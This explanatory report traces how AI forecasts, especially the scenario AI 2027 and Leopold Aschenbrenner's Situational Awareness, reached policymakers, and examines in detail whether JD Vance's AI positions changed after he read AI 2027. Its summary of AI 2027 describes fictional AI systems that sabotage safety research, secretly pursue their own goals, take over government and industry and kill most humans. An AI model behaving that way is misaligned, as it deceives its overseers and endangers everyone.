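# How policymakers received AI forecasts, scenarios and trend reports, 2023–2026

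## What kinds of AI forecast have governments been given, and what would count as influence?

An AI forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or about what will happen once they can do it. Between 2023 and 2026, such claims reached presidents' advisers, ministers and legislators through briefings, hearings, newspaper articles and podcasts. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Definitions of these terms vary, and changing the definition can move a forecast date by years.

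The forecasts came in three forms. A scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future. A trend report takes something researchers have measured for several years and projects it forward. An expert study collects probabilities from many people and combines them into one figure, usually a year.

### A story with dates: AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. In August 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario, which *AI 2027* describes as wrong about many things but right about sweeping export controls on AI chips. Eli Lifland came from competitive forecasting and Thomas Larsen from AI safety research and policy work. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a widely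 read blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said Alexander was probably a very large contributor to the scenario's success.

The authors wrote the story one period at a time. They drafted the stretch up to mid-2025, then the next stretch, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and did it all again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments and act out a crisis. (The AI Futures Project's page of credits has "more than a dozen" exercises, with hundreds of participants.)

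The plot follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads its rivals by three to nine months. In 2025 AI agents are clumsy and expensive. By early 2026 AI makes software progress in the field 1.5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. In early 2027, with coding close to fully automated, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model, the numbers that make up a trained model. AI systems take over more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, which forecasters call recursive self-improvement, and OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Employees notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone quits and leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down.

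From that point the story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on. Its AI systems build successors that share their own goals, spread through government and industry, and control nearly everything by 2030. They then kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer way of building its models, and the new models share people's goals. In both endings, the United States and China strike a deal, and the Chinese AI secretly pursues its own goals.

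Lifland said he and his co-authors wrote two endings for *AI 2027* because they wanted to see what success would look like, worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were, and found the exercise instructive. They had tried for a while to write a happy ending in which the world takes much longer over safety, but could not make the geopolitics believable. The hopeful ending therefore depends on a short pause being enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation". This matters for tracing its effects, because officials who draw a policy from it have supplied that policy themselves. Readers can reach opposite conclusions, wanting to race harder because of the stolen weights or to slow down because of the leaked memo.

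The year in the title is easy to misread, because a forecaster's most likely year (the mode) can differ from the year by which they give a 50% chance (the median). Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. This person also thinks it 85% likely that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

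The year in AI 2027's title was earlier than its authors' median forecasts. A notice added to the scenario's front page on 22 November 2025 states that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031, and acknowledges that the group had not reported the old medians very prominently. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had already explained that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project and that the team kept the earlier year partly "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The authors have since changed their dates more than once, but even at publication,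 an official who had heard only the title would not have known that their medians were later than 2027.

The details of *AI 2027* are also less of a forecast than its general shape. Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are more useful to argue with. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AI ends up with, which were included anyway because the story needed some goals. The story would also have come out too calm if it had always followed the most likely course. If an extreme event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%.

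Lifland also said the team chose to write a story because people read stories to the end and because a story "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. This matters for studying influence because what makes a scenario easy to remember also makes it easy to quote without the probabilities.

### A line on a chart: compute and time horizon

Trend reports have no plot. The two quantities that matter most here are training compute and the time horizon.

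Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. It can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one sustains per second and the length of the training run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second for 100 days perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

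In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4's at 2 × 10^25, about 67 times as much. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so compute doubled about once every five and a half months. Agent-1, the next model from the scenario's fictional company OpenBrain, takes 200 times as much compute as GPT-4. Two models from one company make a poor trend line, and the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate because OpenAI never published one, but the same calculation works with more models. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can work it out before a model exists, and a law can set a compute threshold above which duties begin. But compute measures what goes into a model, and two models with the same compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

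METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models tend to complete the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, not that the model can work for an hour. The same model's horizon is shorter at a stricter success rate, such as 80%.

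Policy discussions of METR's work usually cite the doubling time. If the horizon today is H and it doubles every d months, then after t months it is H × 2^(t/d). Starting from one hour, a doubling time of seven months gives a horizon of a little over three hours after a year and about eleven hours after two. A doubling time of four months gives eight hours after a year and 64 after two. Reaching a working month, about 160 hours, takes a little more than seven doublings, or 51 months at the slower pace and 29 at the faster. The assumed doubling time alone therefore changes the date by nearly two years. It is also uncertain whether the trend will hold, and whether an even chance of success on a tidy, well-specified task is a good guide to performance in a job.

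Some kinds of forecast are also used to produce others. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's original forecasting model used METR's time horizons to estimate when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. The group defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An official who reads a METR chart and then hears the group's date may think that two independent sources agree, when the date is partly based on METR's data.

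### A year from a panel

An expert study starts with a question such as "by what year is there a 50% chance that AI can do X?" AI Impacts, a research group, has asked researchers who have published machine-learning papers questions like this several times since 2016. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus let anyone who registers answer them.

If five people answer 2029, 2032, 2040, 2055 and 2100, the median is the middle answer, 2040. Organisers prefer it to the average, here 2051, because one extreme reply can shift the average a lot but barely changes the median. Some studies instead average everyone's probabilities for each year and report the year when that average passes 50%, which can give a different result from the same people. An official told only that "experts expect it around 2040" would not know that the answers ranged from 2029 to 2100.

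Turning answers into medians also takes guesswork. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 on Metaculus. When the AI Futures Project later reconstructed his record, Lifland converted that to a median of "maybe" about 2070 and noted that the question might not match the group's later definition of AGI. A survey of thousands involves the same guesswork, without a colleague to interpret each respondent's answers. The respondents may also be experts in building AI with no record of predicting it, and many of them will have seen the same charts as everyone else.

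### How political scientists separate the uses of research

A forecast given to a minister may have a large effect or none, and political scientists have argued since the 1970s about how to tell. The classic paper is *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) by Carol Weiss, who had spent years working with the American government on its use of social research. AcaWiki's summary of the paper describes seven models, ranging from the textbook one, in which officials have a problem and research solves it, to tactical use, in which an agency points to research to deflect criticism.

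Weiss thought the textbook picture, in which a study settles a decision, "wildly optimistic". It requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to take it, and a question that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear-cut, arrive while those people are considering the issue, and not offend strong political interests. AI forecasts do badly on these conditions. They are seldom clear-cut (*AI 2027* was written by people whose median forecasts were three years apart), and for much of this period there was often no defined decision for them to settle.

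Later writers sorted the possibilities into fewer boxes, and three of them are enough here.

**Instrumental use** means that a forecast directly shapes a specific decision, rule or budget. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) defines it more strictly, as a study leading people to decisions they would not otherwise have made.

**Conceptual use** means that a forecast changes how an official understands a problem without determining a particular decision. Weiss thought influence usually happened this way, as ideas entered official thinking over years and people forgot where they came from. She warned that wrong or oversimplified ideas spread just as easily, and called the result "endarkenment".

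**Symbolic use** means that an official cites a forecast to support a position already held.

In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, Christina Boswell, a political scientist at Edinburgh, asks why governments keep commissioning research that they ignore. She argues that research has two symbolic uses besides improving policy. It can make an organisation look competent, which she calls the legitimising function, or lend authority to a policy the organisation already prefers, which she calls the substantiating function. A ministry that appoints an expert panel to appear knowledgeable about AI is using expertise to legitimise itself, while a legislator who quotes an AI scenario to win a vote is using it to substantiate a position.

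Boswell treats conceptual use as a kind of instrumental use, because the content of the research matters in both. For AI the two are worth separating, since a minister can come to take superintelligence seriously long before there is a decision to make. Her evidence comes from immigration policy, and she says symbolic use was especially likely in one of her main cases, the European Commission's directorate for justice and home affairs. She shows that symbolic use happens, and how, but not how often.

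The best guide to how often science influences policy is *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. The reviewers share the view that officials who use science are more likely to be justifying an opinion than forming a new one. They treat direct use, such as the formula that turns census counts into seats in Congress, as the exception. They cite an estimate that programmes with a formal link between evidence and funding received less than 0.2% of American non-military discretionary spending in 2011. That narrow measure doesn't capture ideas that influence policy gradually. Still, anyone who claims that a forecast changed a government's policy is claiming something unusual and ought to have strong evidence.

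The reviewers do see value in symbolic use. Once one side argues from evidence, the other side finds that evidence harder to ignore, and over time more of the debate has to address it. A forecast may therefore affect what people debate even if it doesn't change anyone's mind.

### A test for influence

Five questions separate these possibilities, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What stays open |
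|---|---|---|
| Was the official exposed to the forecast? | The official's own account, a briefing record, a witness | Whether the official read all of it, or believed it |
| Did the official cite it? | A speech, transcript or document that names it | Whether the view came before the citation |
| Did a stated position change afterwards? | Dated statements on the same point, before and after | Why it changed |
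| Did a rule or budget change? | The text of the law, order or budget | Whether the forecast played any part |
| Could something else explain the change? | Earlier drafts, rival pressures, events of the same weeks | Reasons that nobody wrote down |

The list resembles the ladder built by Landry and colleagues, which has six rungs, from transmission (the researcher sent the findings) up to application, each resting on the one below. But officials skip rungs, citing things they have not read and acting on things they never cite. Landry and colleagues also relied on self-reports from 1,129 Canadian scholars about what became of their own work. A forecaster's belief that a minister listened is likewise a useful lead, but it needs checking against what the minister said and did.

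Publicity can also mislead observers about influence. *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) lists signs that might distinguish the ways organisations use research, including how they publicise it. An organisation that uses research to get its work right has no particular reason to advertise it. One that wants legitimacy advertises widely, and one that wants to win an argument advertises selectively, to the people it needs to persuade. If she is right, the most publicised citations of AI forecasts are weak evidence of influence, and the strongest influence may be recorded in memos that nobody outside has seen. The test will therefore miss some real effects, particularly slow conceptual ones, such as when a minister picks up a scenario's vocabulary a year after an adviser read it, without knowing the source. Nobody has a good remedy for this, and the National Research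 Council's reviewers doubt that officials themselves can say exactly how they used a piece of research.

An invented case shows why reading and quoting a forecast don't prove that it influenced policy. In January a technology minister tells her parliament that the country must double its data-centre capacity because its rivals are pulling ahead. In April a scenario appears in which superhuman AI arrives within three years. In May she tells an interviewer that she has read it and describes its ending accurately. In September she quotes it in the budget debate, and in December parliament votes 400 million for a national computing centre.

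The minister certainly read the scenario and cited it, and the budget changed. But her position did not, since she had already asked for the same thing in January, three months before the scenario existed. Other events could also explain the budget change. The finance ministry had opened talks with a builder the previous autumn, and a neighbouring country announced a bigger centre in July. A newspaper could accurately report that the minister read the scenario and then secured 400 million, but on this evidence she made symbolic use of it.

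The answer would be different if the April draft of the budget had no money for the centre, and a June memo from the minister's office asked for it and gave the scenario's dates as the reason. That would be good evidence of instrumental use. It would also be different if the money was coming anyway, but the minister, who in January had talked about AI only as an industry to win, asked her officials in October what the government would do if a company lost control of a model. If nothing else that summer had raised the question, she most likely got it from the scenario. That would be conceptual use, even though the scenario had not affected the budget.

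## What did Vice President Vance say about AI 2027, and did his position change?

In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who hosts the podcast *Interesting Times*, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. Later accounts of the scenario's reach into the White House are based on that remark. On 15 May, Douthat had published *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), his conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo about the scenario. He interviewed Vance in Rome a few days later, and the Times published the transcript on 21 May.

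### The remark and what surrounded it

Douthat had asked Vance about the downsides of AI short of an apocalypse, particularly how people would respond to feeling obsolete. He had not asked whether Vance had read anything.

Vance began with jobs. He said that people in the 1970s predicted cash machines would put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but that there are now more tellers than there were then, doing slightly different work for pretty good wages. He expected something similar for truck drivers, who might sleep more and spend their time on the last miles of a delivery. Matthew Yglesias quoted the answer in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* and pointed out that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. He added that the promise of a self-driving truck is that it eliminates the driver's job.

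The bank-teller example also fits badly with the scenario that Vance had read. A cash machine takes over only part of a teller's job, but the superintelligence in *AI 2027* would leave displaced workers little other work to move into. Vance may have had good reasons for rejecting that premise, but he gave none.

Vance's worries were mostly not about the economy. He talked about young people who no longer date, teenagers confiding in chatbots that do not serve their interests, and a world that could soon have no cybersecurity. He ended this list by saying that he was worried and had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat replied that if Vance had read the paper, he had the gist.

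Vance did not name AI 2027, but he very likely meant it by "the paper", since Douthat's guest the week before was Kokotajlo. His claim to have read it is more believable because he volunteered it rather than saying yes to a direct question, and because a vice president whose administration was promoting AI had little to gain by claiming to have read a warning about it. He didn't say whether he had read both endings or only the first few pages, or what he thought of the dates. He had not heard the podcast, so he must have learned of the scenario some other way, but he did not say how.

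Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario", after the computer network that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. Vance called it a good question and said he didn't know, because of the arms race. If the United States paused, he said, the People's Republic of China might not, and Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

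Vance, a convert to Catholicism, ended by saying that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership through the changes AI would bring, but that he thought the church was. He said providing that leadership was one of the most profound and positive things Pope Leo could do, for the world as well as for Catholics.

By his own account, Vance was exposed to AI 2027, which settles the first question in the test for influence. The evidence of citation is weaker. He mentioned the scenario as one more sign that he took AI's dangers seriously, but used none of its dates, mechanisms or recommendations.

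Others have since repeated the claim that Vance read *AI 2027*, but his remark to Douthat is still the only evidence for it. Zvi Mowshowitz counted the remark among the week's surprises "in a good way" in his weekly AI newsletter (*AI #117*), and praised Vance for thinking about the subject "for real". A year later Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the AI Futures Project's next scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, described *AI 2027* as "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance", leaving out what little uncertainty there was.

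### What he had said before the scenario existed

Vance had stated his views on AI well before *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In July 2024, just after Donald Trump chose him as running mate, *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs' Populist* (Wright, 2024) cited a New York Times reporter's description of him as both a champion of reining in the big technology companies and a "strong skeptic" of regulating AI. Wright reported that Vance thought light regulation at home would help America prevail over China. Vance made nearly the same argument to Douthat ten months later, so he did not need *AI 2027* to arrive at it.

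Vance gave his first major policy speech as vice president on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, about seven weeks before AI 2027 appeared. Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, says the speech's core theme was that AI is a transformative technology, and that the United States would lead in it through permissive rules while the European Union risked falling behind through strict ones. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

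Vance organised the speech around four commitments: American AI would be the best in the world and the one other countries chose; governments should avoid "excessive regulation"; AI should be free of ideological bias and not be used for censorship; and the administration would keep to a path that was good for workers. He also warned that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

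Most of what Vance said about AI over the next two years falls under one of these headings, so the speech is the baseline for judging whether his position changed. The visible change between Paris and Rome was in tone. He brushed safety worries aside in February, but in May he listed several of his own and said he was worried.

The scenario might have caused that, but the change of setting explains it at least as well. In Paris he read a prepared speech to foreign governments whose regulations he wanted to discourage. In Rome he talked at length with a fellow Catholic who had asked him about AI's downsides. Yglesias, however, read the Rome interview as a pitch to people in the technology industry who fear that anxious voters will bring about regulation, though he credited Vance with engaging with AI more than Trump or most Democrats had.

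### Was "I don't know" an effect?

People who follow AI policy disagreed about the pause answer almost at once, and two opposite readings of it have survived.

Some took Vance's comments as proof that *AI 2027* had failed. If its purpose was to make powerful people consider a pause on its merits, it had not worked on Vance, who had read it and still saw a pause mainly as something that would help China. In their view, the scenario may even have made things worse. Officials who must choose between pausing and beating China will always choose beating China, they reasoned, so framing the choice this way prepares them to refuse any restraint.

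Others thought it uncharitable to expect more of him. Washington's policy world has treated nearly every new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, and officials usually think of AI as they think of drones, as something in which America should lead. It was therefore unusual for a vice president to hear the words "pause" and "out of control" and not dismiss them. His objection was also reasonable, since an American pause would be risky if nobody could tell whether China had stopped too. Defenders of his answer add that officials had been talking about the race for years before *AI 2027*.

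The optimists are right that Vance could easily have given a flat no, which would have been more consistent with his Paris speech. But Douthat raised both the pause and the arms race in his question, so Vance's mention of them doesn't show what he had taken from his reading. He might have taken from it an answer to his own objection that China might not pause. AI 2027's "slowdown" ending relies on the leading company's head start, and both endings include a deal with China. An official who was using the scenario to think about a pause might have said that it depends on the size of America's lead, or on whether each side could check the other, but Vance only raised the objection.

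Vance's answer is therefore weak evidence of conceptual use. His view of the problem may have broadened, or he may have been politely avoiding a hard question, and the answer fits both explanations equally well. His later statements help to decide between them, because a changed view should show up again.

### From the Action Plan to the Mythos call

Two months later, on 23 July 2025, Vance spoke at a Washington event marking the launch of the administration's AI Action Plan, a programme of deregulation, construction and exports. He said that if Americans regulated themselves to death and China caught up, America's own leaders would be to blame. He showed none of the uncertainty he had expressed to Douthat, though a launch event gave him little reason to voice doubt. His position was the one he had held in 2024, and AI 2027 is not needed to explain it.

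In April 2026, Vance reportedly telephoned the heads of AI companies about a risk after a briefing on Mythos, a new Anthropic model. This fits less well with his earlier pattern of distrusting safety requests from large companies. If the reports are right, the calls are the closest thing in his record to acting directly on information about AI.

That information, however, was about an existing model, whereas *AI 2027* was a story about the future, and the date of the call suggests that the briefing prompted it. *AI 2027* could still have had an earlier influence. When Vance mentioned the paper to Douthat in May 2025, he also said that the world might soon have no cybersecurity, and he may have reacted faster to Mythos because he already expected something like it. But he didn't say that the expectation came from the paper, and warnings about AI and hacking were easy to find elsewhere. The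 call was also part of a wider change in the White House after Mythos, which makes it harder to attribute to Vance's reading a year earlier.

Vance's emphasis shifted that spring. NBC News reported in May that he had become more sceptical of AI in public as polls found voters concerned about it, and that he had stressed the need for new models to protect businesses and consumers from security weaknesses. Voter concern, NBC's explanation, is an ordinary reason for a politician to change emphasis. It is the first explanation to consider because the shift followed the polls and the Mythos briefing more closely than it followed *AI 2027*.

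### The church and the question of control

Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, in the last week of May 2026. It was about human dignity in the age of AI. One of its warnings was that AI could lead to "new forms of slavery", according to Inquirer's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*. Vance told NBC the next day that what he had read of it sounded "very profound". Vance had not yet read the whole text, according to Scanlon's *Vance says Pope Leo’s new encyclical ‘sounds very profound’*.

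He was more careful here about what he had read than he had been with Douthat. The encyclical also had an advantage over *AI 2027* because he had asked for something like it. In the same interview he said that AI raised profound questions about how people relate to one another, what skills workers need and how countries fight wars, and that the church was best placed to lead on them. He had said almost the same thing in Rome a year earlier. Of the views on AI he gave Douthat, his opinion of the Pope's role changed least, and it was not based on a forecast.

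His speech to that year's Air Force Academy graduates reflected the same thinking. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines." That principle applies to any automated weapon, however simple, and doesn't depend on superintelligence or a particular date.

By the summer, journalists were asking whether these remarks added up to a policy. The Atlantic published *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) on 21 June, with a summary line that described his case as part Silicon Valley and part MAGA, Trump's political movement. The article noted that it was unclear how this would turn into policy. Nathaniel Persily, who helps direct Stanford Law School's work on AI, told the magazine he was not surprised, since no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour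 force. Vance did not yet have much of a policy of his own, which makes it hard to test whether his reading changed a rule or a budget.

### September 2026: the pause question returns

Vance spoke about AI at least four times in September 2026, and his remarks were mixed. In a podcast conversation about faith, family and technology, which Axios reported on 2 September, he described "dark spiritual things" around AI and called its use for marriage advice "kind of satanic". These comments extended the worry about chatbots and relationships that he had raised in Rome.

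Less than two weeks later, Vance rejected calls to slow AI down. He said Americans should not be scared of the technology and called AI companies' own requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). This repeated, more briefly, his Paris warning about established companies. On 29 September, at the launch of an accord with industry, he praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

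IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), published the following day, reported that Vance had dismissed the fear of an AI that seizes nuclear weapons and unleashes killer robots, but had warned that the most powerful models already posed significant cybersecurity risks. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* is the kind of outcome he dismissed. His government had been briefed on the cybersecurity risks in April.

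Vance's September 2026 remarks don't quite reverse his 2025 answer in Rome about a pause. Douthat had asked about stopping in an emergency, with AI visibly escaping control, while the 2026 question was whether to slow down in advance. A person can consistently refuse to slow down in advance and still be unsure about stopping in an emergency. But if the Rome answer suggested that Vance was coming round to restraint, by September 2026 he had moved the other way.

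Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, doubted that Vance's misgivings were sincere, calling them a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. This was an opinion piece in Salon, a left-leaning magazine, and Galbraith had no special insight into Vance's motives. Vance does take little political risk by voicing misgivings about satanic marriage advice and dangerous hackers while opposing any slowdown of the industry. But he had much the same misgivings in May 2025, which is some evidence against the idea that he invented them for a campaign.

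### The word "superintelligence"

On 29 September, the day of the accord, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal agencies' official letters, public statements and policy documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented this as the start of a new era.

From the end of September 2026, Vance was using "superintelligence" as the administration's official name for AI of every kind, including chatbots, so the word no longer shows whether a speaker expects machines to surpass people. It is also the central word of *AI 2027*, and counting it in his speeches would otherwise be a useful way to trace the forecast's influence on him. An analyst who did so would find a jump in late 2026 and might mistake it for a delayed effect of his reading.

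Vance used it repeatedly in a speech on 1 December 2026 at Samford University, a Christian college in Alabama. His party had just lost both houses of Congress, and The Straits Times' *Vance tells Republicans to ‘stop licking our wounds’ after losses* (2026) reported that he was weighing a run for president in 2028. The speech was mostly about working people who felt that Republicans were indifferent to them.

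Vance accused the makers of nearly every major AI model of building "extremely" progressive and secular views into its answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). He asked Congress for a law to protect free speech in the age of superintelligence. The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* described this as apparently the first time he had defended free speech in connection with AI, but he had already made ideological bias and censorship one of his four themes in Paris, before AI 2027 was published.

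The clearest change in Vance's stated positions between May 2025 and the end of 2026 was on jobs. CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026), a Russian report based on the White House's recording, says he argued that robots would not take every American's job but could reduce Americans to wage slavery in their own country, because AI might create extreme inequality as well as great prosperity. He had said in Rome that bank tellers kept their jobs and earned decent wages. By December he still expected jobs to survive but warned that they might not pay well.

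It is a poor match for *AI 2027*, though. The main danger in the scenario is that people lose control of AI systems, whereas Vance was describing ordinary workers losing bargaining power to the people who own the machines. That is an older, populist argument, and an election defeat in which voters complained about the cost of living is enough to explain why he made it that month. The encyclical's phrase about new forms of slavery may have contributed, although he had already used the image of enslavement in 2025, with the Chinese as the prospective masters.

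At Samford, The New Republic reports, Vance said superintelligence "will be just fine" and would make people more prosperous, on the condition that "man must be in control of the robots, not the other way around." He based this on Genesis, where God gives man dominion over the earth. He treated staying in control as a principle to remember and a matter of the choices Americans make. In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the people at OpenBrain lose control even though they intend to keep it.

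## Did forecasts of AGI within a few years strengthen the case for racing China?

When Vance told Douthat that China might carry on if the United States paused, he was repeating one step of an argument that had circulated in Washington for about a year. Its proponents argued that AGI was only a few years away, that the first country to build it would gain an advantage its rivals could not undo, and that China wanted it and was not far behind. They concluded that the American government should help its companies go faster, protect their laboratories from spies and keep the best chips out of China.

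Forecasts of AGI within a few years provide less of the case for racing China than they seem to. The case depends on five premises, one of which is usually left unstated, and only the first is a plain forecast.

| Premise | What could support it |
|---|---|
| AGI will arrive within a few years | Trends in compute and task length, the judgement of experts and companies |
| The first country to build it gains a lasting lead | Strategic reasoning, plus a guess at how fast AI would then improve itself |
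| China is trying to build AGI and is close | Intelligence, Chinese policy documents, comparisons of models |
| Governments can change who gets there first | Experience with export controls, contracts and industrial policy |
| The winner will be able to control what it builds | Safety research, which has not settled the question |

The least familiar step in the argument is that a short lead could become a lasting one. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one and both move at the same speed. If a laboratory with AGI can hand its research over to the machines and move ten times as fast, the American one makes five years of progress in the six months before the Chinese one reaches AGI. If that is enough to produce weapons or defences that the other side can't match, the race is over. If research only doubles in speed, the lead grows to one year of progress, which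 the loser can probably tolerate. The lead disappears if a spy copies the American model, so people who make this argument worry a great deal about security.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040, but the early date adds urgency. A government that expects AGI in 2027 has to act in the next budget or two and can't wait to see whether the other premises hold, as it could if it expected AGI in 2040.

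### Situational Awareness and its readers

The best-known statement of the whole argument before *AI 2027* was *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him two months earlier, saying he had leaked internal information. He said the real reason was a memo warning that OpenAI could not stop foreign spies from stealing its models.

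Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", based on trends in computing power and algorithms. Training compute was growing about tenfold every two years, and better algorithms were adding about the same again. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute about 10,000-fold over four years, before counting what he called "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools to use. He reasoned that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so another jump of that size should produce systems able to do the work of AI researchers.

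Dubach (2026) notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the essay's forecasts, that the trends multiply. Small errors in each therefore compound. If both trends ran at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, the four-year gain would be about 1,600-fold instead of 10,000-fold. The step from more compute to a cleverer "student" is shakier still, because no set amount of compute corresponds to a school year.

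Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would soon follow AGI, which he dated to 2027, and would give whichever of the United States or China had it a decisive economic and military advantage. He meant officials to read this. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) compares his ambition to that of George Kennan, whose 1946 "Long Telegram" helped persuade American leaders that the Soviet Union was a threat.

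By the test for influence, officials' exposure to the essay is likely but undocumented. Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed it around, and that Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers by 2025, but names none of them. The only named reader close to the White House is Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, who praised the essay on social media. She held no office at the time, and there is no public evidence that she pressed its argument on her father.

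Washington had other sources for the date too. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google head Eric Schmidt founded to work on technological rivalry with China, wrote that AGI "could arrive as soon as 2025-2027" (SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence*). A longtime AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories and that his achievement was packaging them well. If so, officials would probably have met the argument without him, though perhaps later and in a duller form.

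### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contained 32 recommendations, and this one came first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the 12 commissioners, all of whom voted for the report.

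They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges American suppliers to fill those orders ahead of nearly everything else.

The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system can match people without beating the best of them at everything, and forecasters often expect the two to happen years apart. Congress could not have used this definition to tell when the programme had succeeded.

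Nearly all the evidence in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), concerns the third premise, how close China was. The commissioners found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models. They cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Engineers and industry insiders had told the New York Times that Chinese generative AI lagged by at least a year, and Alibaba's chairman had said two years. But some analysts thought two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 on certain measures by June 2024.

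The chapter gives no forecast of when AGI might arrive. The commissioners argue for urgency on the grounds that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. They make the same claim about quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries. Critics quickly pointed out that the report, nearly 800 pages long, mentions AGI only a few times, always in recommendations. They also objected that nothing in it supported commissioner Jacob Helberg's statement to Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Some compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded a build-up to match Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist.

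Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, explained his reasoning in a February 2025 interview with Axios (2025). He said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that America had to get there first. He had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This worst-case reasoning depends on believing that AGI is possible and that companies are pursuing it, but not on a forecast of when it will arrive.

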